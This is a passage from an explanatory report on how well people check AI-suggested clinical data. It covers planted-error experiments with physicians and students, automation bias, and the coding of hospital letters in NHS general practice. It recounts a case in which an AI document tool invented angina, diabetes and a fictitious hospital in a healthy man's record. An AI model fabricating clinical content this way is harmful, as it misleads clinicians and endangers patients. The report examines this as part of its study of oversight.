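An experiment with members of the public did measure how many wrong facts people caught. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong, and the researchers had made these errors plausible. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact, and a third saw an AI's explanation of it.

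The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
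| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read explanations caught only about half as many errors as the others. They made up for this by accepting nearly all the right answers, which were more than twice as common as wrong ones. People given paragraphs rejected more right answers, perhaps because they could not find confirmation in the text.

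This supports showing the source rather than an argument for the answer. The paragraphs seemed to work less well for lists and summaries than for single facts, though the difference from the whole article was not significant. The readers were also lay people with short articles, and those given paragraphs could not open the rest of the article. Mount Sinai's reviewers could open the full note, but the model that proposed the value also chose the quotation, so the quotation would tend to support the value even when a better passage contradicted it.

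*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, also supports showing evidence on its own. Search results and quotations improved people's judgements on difficult items without making them over-reliant on the AI. When the screen also showed the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, people followed the AI too readily. The evidence stopped helping as people got better at the task, which is a reason to doubt that a benefit measured over 10 patients will last for years.

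Reviewers may also ignore the links. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants opened at least one of the listed sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Mount Sinai's screen displayed the relevant notes prominently, which should help, but Neuse and colleagues don't report how often reviewers opened a full note.

### When clinicians disagree about the right answer

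A single clinician experienced with this kind of record set the reference standard at Mount Sinai. Independent raters agreed on only 70% of values. For comparison, *Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* describes 90% agreement as high for its task.

Agreement depends heavily on the data field. In earlier work on Crohn's disease at Mount Sinai, Marshall, Peraza and colleagues cite agreement scores from 0.54 to 0.98 for tasks such as classifying how the disease behaves. When a cancer registry in India abstracted 101 cases a second time, the two versions agreed on every patient's name and sex but on only 72.3% of tumour site codes, according to *Quality assessment of a rural population-based cancer registry (PBCR) at Ratnagiri, Maharashtra*.

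Disagreement limits the accuracy a study can measure, because even a perfect reviewer is marked wrong wherever the reference is wrong. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a study of software that classifies tweets, goes further, proposing that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a classifier. *SemClinBr*, a project to label Portuguese clinical notes, quotes the opposite view, that agreement sets no such limit and only indicates how hard the task is.

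The second view is more convincing here. Suppose two hurried raters each get 84% of answers right and never make the same mistake. They agree on 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, of the answers. Against a flawless reference, each would still score 84%, and a more careful colleague could score 100%. So Mount Sinai's 89% isn't suspicious merely because it exceeds 70%.

The quality of the reference matters more, and the paper gives conflicting figures for it. According to the methods section, when independent raters agreed with each other, the reference matched them 81% of the time. According to the limitations section, when both manual reviewers agreed, the reference matched them in every case. These may describe different sets of reviews. If the first figure is right, the two raters agreed on 70% of values and the reference differed from them on 19% of those, or 13% of all values. If the raters were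 right in all of those cases, a perfect reviewer could score only 87%, slightly less than the assisted reviewers did. Presumably the raters were sometimes wrong, or the 207 scored answers were easier than the rest.

Errors in the reference probably don't explain the gap between 68% and 89%, because both ways of working were compared with the same reference. But some of the manual reviewers' 65 mismatches, which are behind the 68%, may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous record, since these reviewers disagreed with the reference clinician about as often as raters disagreed with one another. A second expert could recode the disputed values blind to help determine which mismatches are errors.

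### Values the reviewers could not see

Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that values the model missed were invisible to the reviewer, and they want a later version to let reviewers correct these omissions. This is a serious flaw in a review tool. In Levy and colleagues' study, people with suggestions still found 58% of the terms the software had missed, because they had the note in front of them. At Mount Sinai, the reviewer started from the model's values, so anything the model missed was also missing from the database unless the reviewer happened to notice it in an open note and had a way to enter it.

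The flaw also makes the review look faster. Reviewers spent no time searching for values that the screen didn't show, so a model that missed more values would have made them even faster. Suppose five of a patient's 30 fields are blank and a reviewer searches the record for each, at the manual average of 19 seconds per field. The review would then take 5.2 minutes instead of 3.6. That is still well under 9.4 minutes, but it may be an underestimate, because confirming that a value is missing from 279 notes takes longer than finding one that is there.

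One omission can lead to others. To save computing time, the software worked in two stages and skipped questions that answers from the first stage had made irrelevant, such as the details of a cancer in a patient with no history of cancer. If the first stage missed a cancer, the software never looked for its details.

The paper's results on family history of cancer are hard to reconcile. When tested alone, MedGemma found no values for it, although the reference contained some. Yet Neuse and colleagues cite it as an example of where assisted reviewers were more accurate than manual ones. They attribute this to the model bringing up information that a hurried person overlooks, which it can't have done if it found nothing. The two results may concern slightly different fields, since one chart refers to the types of cancer in the family. Or reviewers may have found the answer themselves in the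 timeline of notes.

Some evidence points to the same problem in other fields. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023) describes a tool for criminal justice documents that picks out passages for a person to validate. According to Irons and colleagues, people who used such passages worked faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information.

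### Reviewing five fields out of more than 150

Reviewers could save more time by checking only the fields that need judgement. *EndoExtract* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed on this principle for ultrasound reports on endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The team first watched two research assistants in Australia copy findings into spreadsheets. Opening a report took four or five steps through a secure connection and shared folders. The assistants highlighted the same kinds of passage by hand in every report and lost concentration in long sessions. They trusted measurements, such as the size of the womb, but doubted interpretive wording.

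EndoExtract therefore requires a person to review only five interpretive fields, such as the type of endometriosis and whether there are nodules on particular ligaments. The software accepts more than 150 numerical fields automatically, although users can open and edit them. For the five fields, one click opens the original report with the evidence highlighted. The software can process up to 5,000 reports in the background, and reviewers then work through a table of results at their own pace. They can stop when they are tired, which should help with fatigue, but nothing prevents them from going too fast.

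Li and colleagues preferred to direct users' attention by type of field rather than by confidence scores, which would require users to keep weighing the model's uncertainty. Confidence flags had no noticeable effect in Levy and colleagues' study, so this approach is sensible to try. But the division is based on which fields two assistants trusted, and Li and colleagues report no error rates for either type. A model can copy a measurement perfectly and assign it to the wrong ovary. If, hypothetically, each of 150 unreviewed fields had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 78% of reports would contain at least one wrong number. A team could estimate the real error rate by checking the numbers in a random sample of reports before it stopped reviewing them.

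Nobody has tested whether EndoExtract saves time or catches errors in daily use. It was evaluated in a workshop with four experts that included a walkthrough of a single report. The experts described the work as "checking and correcting" instead of data entry. Highlights made interpretive text easier to judge, but numbers still took effort to verify because the reader had to work out what each one referred to. This finding is awkward because EndoExtract makes reviewing numbers optional, and reviewers who choose to check them get less help.

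The experts at the workshop also worried that highlights would encourage skimming and give false reassurance. They preferred a blank field to an unsupported value, and asked for blanks to be easy to spot. Mount Sinai's software could also mark blanks, although this would only alert reviewers to the need for a search and wouldn't shorten it.

### Knowing which note to believe

A source link shows that a statement appears in a note, but clinicians often have reasons to distrust a particular note. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues spent eight months designing an abstraction tool called Libretto with nine cancer researchers from seven teams. In 28 sessions, they discussed the researchers' needs and watched them set up 14 real abstraction tasks, only two of which went through without significant difficulties.

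The researchers liked jumping from an extracted value to its place in the note. One said that it "makes it easy to verify". Another said that their team took the date of diagnosis only from pathology specimens or surgery, never from clinicians' notes, which are not always accurate. Date of diagnosis was also the field where Mount Sinai saved the most time. A reviewer who follows a link to a clinic letter, finds the same date there and accepts it in 13 seconds has checked that the model copied the letter correctly, but the date in the letter could still be wrong.

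Even a single note can contradict itself. One researcher found two cancer stages in the same pathology report and would have used the one from the diagnostic section rather than the one from the clinical history. Doctors also copy text from earlier notes, so a mistake may appear in ten places and look well supported, and a link to any of them would seem to confirm it.

Some answers aren't stated in any single passage. Whether a cancer has come back may depend on a biopsy, a scan and a doctor's assessment from different months. One researcher teaches students to judge how well a patient is coping from signs such as a walking aid or a nursing home address, because often nobody has recorded a score. The software could link to the mention of a walking aid, but a reviewer would still have to decide what it implied. Negative results are even harder to check, because Libretto's model sometimes returned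 one only because the batch of text it was processing didn't mention the subject.

The researchers also used the links to decide whether a set of instructions was good enough to run on all patients. One checked five patients at a time, adjusted the instructions until the results looked right, and then ran them on 100. Five clean records are weak evidence, because even if 45% of records contained an error, five in a row would be clean about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is greater still because the researcher stops adjusting when the results look good. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the finished data with a blinded check, so the researchers' favourable impression remains untested.

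They suggest that future tools should alert users to conflicts between notes. At Mount Sinai, that could mean showing the pathology report beside the clinic letter whenever the two gave different dates of diagnosis. The reviewer would then have to read both passages and decide which date to use. This would take longer than 13 seconds, but it would check whether the date was right as well as whether it had been copied correctly.

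## Experiments that planted errors for clinicians to catch

Neuse and colleagues did not report how many of the model's mistakes their reviewers caught. Researchers can measure this directly by planting known errors among correct suggestions and calculating the share that reviewers correct, called the detection rate. Levy and colleagues did this with removed and wrong labels. In two experiments closer to ordinary clinical work, physicians missed about two-thirds of the planted errors and medical students missed more than three-quarters.

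### What an ordinary log leaves out

An ordinary log records what the reviewer did with each suggestion, but not whether the suggestion was right. If a coder changes 4% of suggestions, the software may be wrong 4% of the time, or it may be wrong 20% of the time, with the coder catching one mistake in five.

Published figures from live systems often don't show how many errors clinicians missed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication (2025)* found from a New York health system's audit logs that 75 professionals used 19.4% of the replies that software had drafted for them. This measures how often they wanted a draft, and some of the drafts they used may have been wrong. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with software that listens to the consultation and rated 356 of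 them for errors, but they could only report the errors they noticed.

Researchers who plant errors know the right answers in advance. They still need to count the correct suggestions that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Ideally, they also have people do the same task without the software, to see how many of the same errors people make on their own.

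### Twenty physicians and eighteen drafted replies

Many American practices let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and software can now draft the replies. Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors.

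Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four planted errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

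At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis error. Judging from the average, about seven caught each of the others, so the typo was nearly as likely to go uncorrected as the missed emergency. But with only 20 physicians, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference in how often physicians caught each error.

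Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A practice that treated every edited draft as checked would have counted these as successful reviews.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, and 75% thought they were safe to use. At least 17 of the 18 physicians who said they trusted the drafts had just sent a patient a reply with an error in it.

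Every message came with a draft, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made on their own. Some might well have given outdated vaccination advice without a draft. The patients were also fictitious, whereas a family doctor often knows the patient. The New York clinicians used only about a fifth of their drafts. If they tended to discard the bad ones, fewer errors would get through than in an exercise where the physician has to work from every draft.

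### Prescribing with faulty alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), the full version of the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students described earlier, did include unaided work. Each student worked through nine scenarios, each listing several medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. Doctors and pharmacists advised on the scenarios, and a pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. This preparation matters because a planted error is useful only if everyone agrees it is an error.

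In three scenarios the safety alerts worked, and in three they were switched off. In the other three they gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. The researchers randomized which scenarios had which alerts, so harder cases can't explain the results.

Students missed the dangerous medicine 49.1% of the time without alerts, 8.3% with working alerts and 77.8% with faulty ones. Faulty alerts raised the miss rate by about 29 percentage points, but they did not cause most of the misses, because the same students missed nearly half of the errors without alerts.

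False warnings had an even larger effect. When an alert wrongly warned against a medicine the patient needed, students left it out 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts.

Working alerts prevented so many errors that even unreliable alerts could have been useful. On these figures, students would have missed fewer dangerous medicines with alerts than without them if the alerts worked in more than about 41% of scenarios. A poor detection rate is a reason to improve the review, but it doesn't by itself show that people would do better without the software.

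### Which pages the students opened

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* compares the students' errors with the log of their visits to the drug reference. The comparison excludes scenarios in which the researchers interrupted the students. The table covers visits to the reference page for the dangerous medicine.

| | No alerts | Working alerts | Faulty alerts |
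|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the error after opening it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Missed the error overall | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |

With faulty alerts, students opened the page about a third as often as they did without alerts, but this explains less than half of the extra missed errors. If they had opened it 47.1% of the time and the other faulty-alert figures had stayed the same, they would still have missed about 65% of the errors.

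Students who didn't open the page also did much worse with faulty alerts. Without alerts they caught 42.5% of the errors, presumably because they already knew the medicine was unsafe. With faulty alerts they caught 17.2%. They may have thought less about the prescription as well as looking it up less often.

The two groups may also have differed in other ways. A student might open a page because something already seems wrong, so the visit would partly result from noticing the problem. The researchers think it very likely that less checking caused more errors. That is reasonable, but the log alone isn't enough to prove it.

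The log also shows that, among students who used the reference, the share of time they spent in it fell from 33.6% in scenarios with three medicines to 19.5% in those with eight. Combining these shares with the median scenario times gives a rough estimate of 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 seconds per medicine falling to 8. This suggests that students set aside about a minute for checking and divided it among the medicines, however many there were. If chart abstractors do the same, adding fields to a form would leave less time to check each one. In this experiment, however, students did not miss significantly more errors in the longer scenarios.

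### Why a log is better than a questionnaire

Questionnaires about checking rely on people to remember what they did and judge how well they did it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the British general practitioners who used AI note-taking software said they found errors in 10% to 30% of its documents. Doctors can report only the errors they notice, so a doctor who finds errors in 10% of notes may have caught them all or missed many more.

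Honest answers can also mislead. Students in the prescribing experiment opened at least one reference page in 65% of scenarios, but opened the page that would have exposed the error in only 36%. Many of them could have said truthfully that they used the reference. Logs show the difference because they record which page someone opened and when. They also don't depend on how careful people believe they were, which was a poor guide in Levy and colleagues' study.

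A coding service could collect the same kind of evidence by logging whether the reviewer opened the source passage before accepting a code. If the screen showed only the code, a reviewer who accepted it without opening the passage can't have checked it. But reviewers can open the passage and still miss the error. When given faulty alerts, students missed nearly half of the errors even after opening the right page, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". The log therefore gives only an upper limit on how much checking took place, and the service would still need to plant errors to find out whether the checking worked.

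### Training, and what carries over to codes

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a more recent randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the group with the errors did significantly worse, so the course did not fully protect them. We can't tell how much the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. The other group also had correct advice rather than none, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

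Reviewing clinical notes is closer to coding, because the reviewer compares a document with what happened in the consultation. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose training medical students on AI-written notes with planted omissions, inaccuracies and invented details. Teachers would score the detection rate separately for each type of error and compare it with how well the students thought they had done. Raka and colleagues say no study has yet measured whether trainees catch the errors in such notes.

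These experiments tested drafted messages and prescriptions, not coded entries. Coding errors should be easier to catch because the answer is usually in the letter, but coders handle many more items, and a wrong code seldom looks as alarming as a lethal prescription. There is no good reason to expect a coding office to have the same miss rates of 67% or 78%.

Some of this behaviour should still carry over to coding. Students rarely looked up a dangerous medicine that the faulty alerts had missed, and a coder may not look for a diagnosis that the software didn't suggest, as Levy and colleagues saw with unmarked terms. The typo in Biro's experiment, which most of the physicians missed, is also close to a coding error, since spotting it mostly requires careful reading. A coder who corrects one code on a list but accepts the wrong one below it is acting like someone who edits a draft without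 fixing its error.

### When errors become rare

People may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because a reviewer who has checked 200 suggestions and found nothing wrong will see little reason to check the next one. Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, citing an experiment in which people monitored gauges and other displays. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

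There is little clinical evidence for this. Neither Biro nor Lyell varied how often the software was wrong, so their results can't show what happens as errors become rarer. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot of AI note-taking software in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% without edits. The commentary treats the unedited notes as a sign that people stop checking, but a clinician who reads a correct note carefully will also sign it without edits. Levy and colleagues' results are more relevant because their participants were less likely to search for a missing label among terms that the software usually handled well. However, the study compared different terms, rather than the same terms with errors at different rates.

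How rare errors are is also hard to separate from how difficult they are to spot. Better software probably stops making obvious mistakes first, such as the pregnancy code on an elderly man, leaving the plausible ones. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors even if they were just as attentive.

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse record. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 suggestions, each checked for 1.5 minutes.

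| Wrong suggestions | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 150 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 37.5 minutes |
| 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 | 5 hours |

When the software goes from 200 errors to 100, the record gets slightly worse, with 60 errors left in it instead of 50, because reviewers miss 60% of the errors instead of 25%. When the software makes only 20 errors, reviewers miss three-quarters of them, but the record is much better than at the start because only 15 remain. Once the software makes fewer than 50 errors, the record must be better than it was originally, even if reviewers catch none. This assumes that the errors are equally serious and that reviewers don't introduce new ones.

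The danger is therefore greatest while software is good enough for people to trust it but still makes more errors than the old process left. Once it makes fewer, the larger problem is that reviewers spend a lot of time to catch few errors. A service in the last row spends 25 hours checking to remove five errors. It might do better to focus on the suggestions most likely to be wrong, or on those where a mistake would do the most harm.

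### Do these tests make reviewers look too careful?

Planted-error experiments usually contain far more errors than daily work does, because researchers need enough of them to measure how often people catch them. Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%) were wrong. In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Lyell's students had faulty alerts in half of the scenarios where alerts were switched on. If frequent errors keep people alert, reviewers in a real office would catch an even smaller share of errors than the participants in these experiments did.

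This objection is strongest when participants can tell how often the software fails, and Lyell's students may not have been able to. The researchers had told them that the alerts were "highly accurate" though occasionally wrong, and debriefed them only at the end. A student who rarely opened the reference was unlikely to discover the true error rate. The researchers also set no time limit and told the students to take as much care as they would with a real patient, which should have made them more vigilant than a junior doctor on a busy ward.

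Other features of these experiments, however, would raise the miss rates. No patient could come to harm, and the students had little experience of prescribing. Lyell and colleagues say that their experiment can't establish how common these errors are in clinical settings. The difference between the miss rates with and without faulty alerts is better evidence than either rate alone, because the same students worked under the same artificial conditions both times.

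Raka and colleagues point out that review protects patients only if the reviewer can do it and actually does it. A simulation mainly tests whether the reviewer can do it. To test whether the review happens, a service would have to plant errors in ordinary work, rarely enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. Collecting enough errors to estimate a detection rate would then take much longer, and the service would need a reliable way to remove any missed planted errors before anyone used the record.

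## Coding hospital letters in British general practice

When a patient in England leaves hospital or sees a specialist, the hospital writes to the patient's general practice, where someone enters the diagnoses in the record as SNOMED CT codes. Software now suggests many of those codes, so reviewing suggestions is already part of the daily work. Practices say that a person approves every suggestion, but the main NHS guidance does not ask them to measure how well that person checks.

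### From the letter to the record

In a procedure from ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, a team of patient record coordinators codes discharge summaries, clinic letters, test results and imaging results by hand (ELFT, 2023). The coordinators have probably never met the patient, so they depend on the letter.

Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), a June notice to patients, describes the newer arrangement, in which software reads the letter and suggests codes. The practice tells patients, "Every code and update is reviewed and validated by our trained practice staff." Taken literally, this promises a check for wrong codes but not for missing ones. Staff will find missing codes only if they also read the letter, and the practice doesn't say whether they do.

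Some review screens let the reviewer see the whole letter. Slides from BetterLetter, which sells letter-coding software, show the letter on the review screen with coding instructions and buttons for adding a code, a task or a note. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study could also see the whole source, but they still missed many of the terms that the software hadn't marked.

NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) counted 197 practices with letter filing and coding software in the South East of England, or between a quarter and a third of practices there. The count is rough because it relies on what suppliers reported. Anima Health accounts for 93 of the 197, but it reported the same 93 practices for its software that sorts patients' requests, so some of them may not use its letter software. BetterLetter is listed under two company names, with 12 practices each time. One supplier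 didn't respond.

Suppliers also say that the software saves time. OneAdvanced's *Clinical Coding AI Agent* advertises precise codes "in moments", and Anima promises to save "hours per day". OneAdvanced gives no figures or study to support its claim, and "moments" can only describe the time the software takes to suggest codes, not the time staff take to check them. However, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, lists as a risk in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that the need for human oversight of AI can increase workload.

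### How a false diabetes diagnosis entered a record

One failure of this kind of review reached the press in July 2025. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s in London who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, a new entry appeared in his general practice record, labelled as a summary "generated by Annie AI", Anima's tool for processing incoming documents.

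The entry recorded that the man had come in with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina caused by coronary artery disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses. According to the patient and several of his other records, which Nolan saw, none of this was true. The entry didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode.

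Those details suggest that the software did more than misread a letter about tonsillitis. The text looks like a sample document, which the model might have copied from somewhere or made up. This is a guess, because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions about the case.

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, said that a medical summariser, whose job includes condensing documents for the record, reviewed the entry and spotted the mistake. The summariser began correcting it but was distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version".

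The practice seems to have learned of the error only by luck. The patient received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. He briefly worried that he had undiagnosed diabetes, then decided the letter must be an administrative mistake. He already had a routine blood test booked for the next day, where the nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his record with him. He later requested his full records and found the entry from Annie.

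Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said the practice makes limited use of supervised AI, that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both may be right. The summariser made the final mistake, but only because the software had invented a heart condition that someone then had to remove.

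### What one case can and cannot show

The practice required a review and one took place, but the false diagnosis still entered the record. If Noble's account is right, this wasn't rubber-stamping, because the summariser noticed the error. In an experiment that counted noticed errors, the review would count as a success. A log of saved changes would probably make it look as if the summariser had accepted the entry without editing it. To judge a review, a service therefore has to check what ended up in the record.

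The software's design may also have contributed. A screen could warn someone who starts editing a draft and then tries to save the original, but we don't know whether Anima's did. The account of the review comes only from Noble, and Nolan doesn't report that anyone outside the NHS checked it against the system's logs.

This case can't show how often such errors get through, because nobody has published how many letters the practice processed or how many other false entries it found. The error was unusually easy to discover. A diabetes diagnosis leads to a screening invitation, the patient was young and knew he was well, and he had an appointment the next day. If the software had invented only the angina, the entry might have stayed in his record for years. The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan said that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise anything was wrong.

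Noble's description of the error as a one-off would be more convincing if the practice had looked for others. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the practice would need to recheck about 300 randomly chosen letters and find no serious errors to be reasonably confident that the rate of serious errors was below 1%. Nolan mentions no such check.

Even a perfect comparison with the letter would miss some mistakes, because the letter itself can be wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports findings by Healthwatch England, which represents patients, about software that writes notes from recorded consultations. If a hospital doctor overlooks a wrong drug name or diagnosis and it goes into the letter, the practice's reviewer will see a code that matches the letter.

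### How often two clinicians choose the same code

Some codes are clearly wrong, such as a diabetes code for a man without diabetes, but many letters leave room for disagreement. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, measured this disagreement using 708 lines from the diagnosis lists in 100 outpatient rheumatology letters from Salford Royal Hospital. Two practising rheumatologists independently coded the lines in SNOMED CT. They had 291 lines in common but did not know which ones. A commercial program, IMO Concept Tagger, also coded every line.

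A panel of four rheumatologists then agreed on the best coding for 102 lines, with a general physician to settle disputes. The panel also judged whether each code captured what the doctor had meant. The figures comparing the clinicians with the panel are averages across the two coders.

| | Clinicians matched each other | Clinicians matched the panel | Software matched the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
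| All lines | 73% | 78% | 62% |
| Lines with one diagnosis | 82% | 88% | 77% |
| Lines with several diagnoses | 8% | 21% | 0% |
| Panel rated the codes good or acceptable | – | 98% | 88% |

The two clinicians chose different codes for about a quarter of the lines, even though they had the same speciality, the same written guidelines and no software to influence them. They matched exactly on only 8% of the lines with several diagnoses, but there were few of these lines, and 8% could be as little as one line in 12.

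In 90% of cases, the clinicians' codes were no more than two steps apart in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, but even two steps can matter. The software coded "shoulder tendonitis" as a disorder of a tendon in the shoulder region, which is two steps away, and the panel considered this too broad. Del-Pinto and colleagues note that another specialist might have accepted it, and that whether a code is acceptable depends on what it is for. A broad code is enough for a researcher looking for anyone with arthritis, but not for a department looking for one type.

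This means a second coder will disagree with the first fairly often, even when neither has been careless. A practice that recodes a sample of letters blind and counts every difference as a mistake will make its reviewers look much worse than they are. The practice also needs to decide which differences would affect a patient's care.

By that standard, the software did worse than you would expect from its 62% match rate. About 38% of its codings didn't match the panel's, and the panel rated 12% unacceptable, so about a third of its mismatches were serious, compared with about a tenth of the clinicians' (2% out of 22%). In a line about a heart attack, for example, the software misread "RAD", which apparently meant an artery, as reactive airway disease, a breathing problem. A reviewer who saw only the list of codes might not notice the error, because many heart patients also have trouble breathing.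 The clinicians made serious mistakes too. One coded "mild colitis" only as a disorder of the colon, while the software correctly chose colitis.

The study may overstate how well the clinicians did, because both sat on the panel that decided the right answers, and the panel could see their codes while deciding. The software's maker, Intelligent Medical Objects, initially funded the work, and one of the researchers was affiliated with the company, so any resulting bias would probably have favoured the software. The software is also old (the letters date from 2013 to 2017), and today's language models may well do better.

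The task differed from a practice's in ways that could raise or lower agreement. The hospital had already extracted the diagnoses, so the coders didn't have to search the letters for them, a step at which omissions tend to happen. But they saw each line without the rest of the letter, and that context might have settled some of their doubts. Nobody reviewed the software's codes. If the clinicians had seen its suggestions first, they would probably have agreed with each other more often, as happened when Gallifant and colleagues showed research staff a model's grades.

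### What the NHS asks of reviewers and practices

Two national safety standards apply to this software, DCB0129 for the company that makes it and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a practice has to read the maker's risk assessment and then write its own, with a log of possible hazards and what it will do about each one. It also needs a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered senior clinician with training in risk management. The local integrated care board, which plans NHS services in the area, can help, but the practice remains responsible.

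Small practices may struggle to do this. In advice about note-taking software, SSLMCs, an organisation that represents local GPs, called it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer. NHS England reported that no integrated care board in the South East had commissioned any of the AI products it surveyed, so each practice or local network of practices had to choose and assess its own. Makers of letter-coding software didn't consistently provide evidence that they met DCB0129, even though their products change patient records directly.

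A practice's hazard log might list a wrong code as a hazard and staff review as the safeguard. That would record that the practice intends to check codes, but it would still have no evidence that the checking works.

The rules are also vague about who should review the output. NHS England says letter-coding software is not a medical device because it doesn't diagnose or treat. Yet Annie, which also writes summaries, is registered as a device in the lowest-risk class. According to Nolan, a clinician must review output from AI tools in that class before it enters the record. Describing the London case, Noble mentions only a summariser, and Chiddingfold promises review by "trained practice staff".

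The instructions are clearer for note-taking software. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the medicines and devices regulator in July, says users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also tells organisations to consider automation bias and to keep monitoring risks and outcomes. But the letter is addressed to hospital trusts, integrated care boards and regional directors, and doesn't cover software that codes incoming letters.

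Practices have to show CQC inspectors that people are overseeing the software, through audits, a log of significant incidents or other work to improve quality. An incident log can only include errors that someone has noticed, such as the false diabetes diagnosis. An audit of filed letters could find unnoticed errors, but CQC doesn't specify how many letters to check, whether to look for missing codes, or how many errors would be too many. North Central London ICB, an integrated care board, also tells practices to keep monitoring risks and outcomes after they introduce a system.

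Neither CQC's guidance nor NHS England's guideline for practices requires a practice to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, how many errors remain after review, or how long reviewers spend on each letter. A practice could therefore follow both without knowing whether its staff read the letters.

This could change, because NHS England is revising the two safety standards, which date from 2018 in their current versions. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, focus groups of software makers, care providers and safety officers said the standards lacked rules for AI and needed stronger monitoring after a system goes live. A consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

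The revised standards may also have more legal force. NHS England's guideline for practices calls compliance mandatory, but the review says organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions. Recent changes in the law would let NHS England make future versions binding, including on software companies.

Stricter rules would still need someone to enforce them. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports research that found nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance with the existing standards. The research did not include general practice, so compliance there is unknown, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*.

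## Reviewing billing codes when extra codes bring extra payment

In most of the reviews described so far, wrong codes and missing codes were both simply errors, but in an American hospital they also have opposite effects on income. Adding a diagnosis can raise the payment for a stay by thousands of dollars, and deleting one can lower it by as much. A reviewer can check diligently for one kind of error and hardly at all for the other, and the usual measures of review may not show it.

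### How a diagnosis sets the payment

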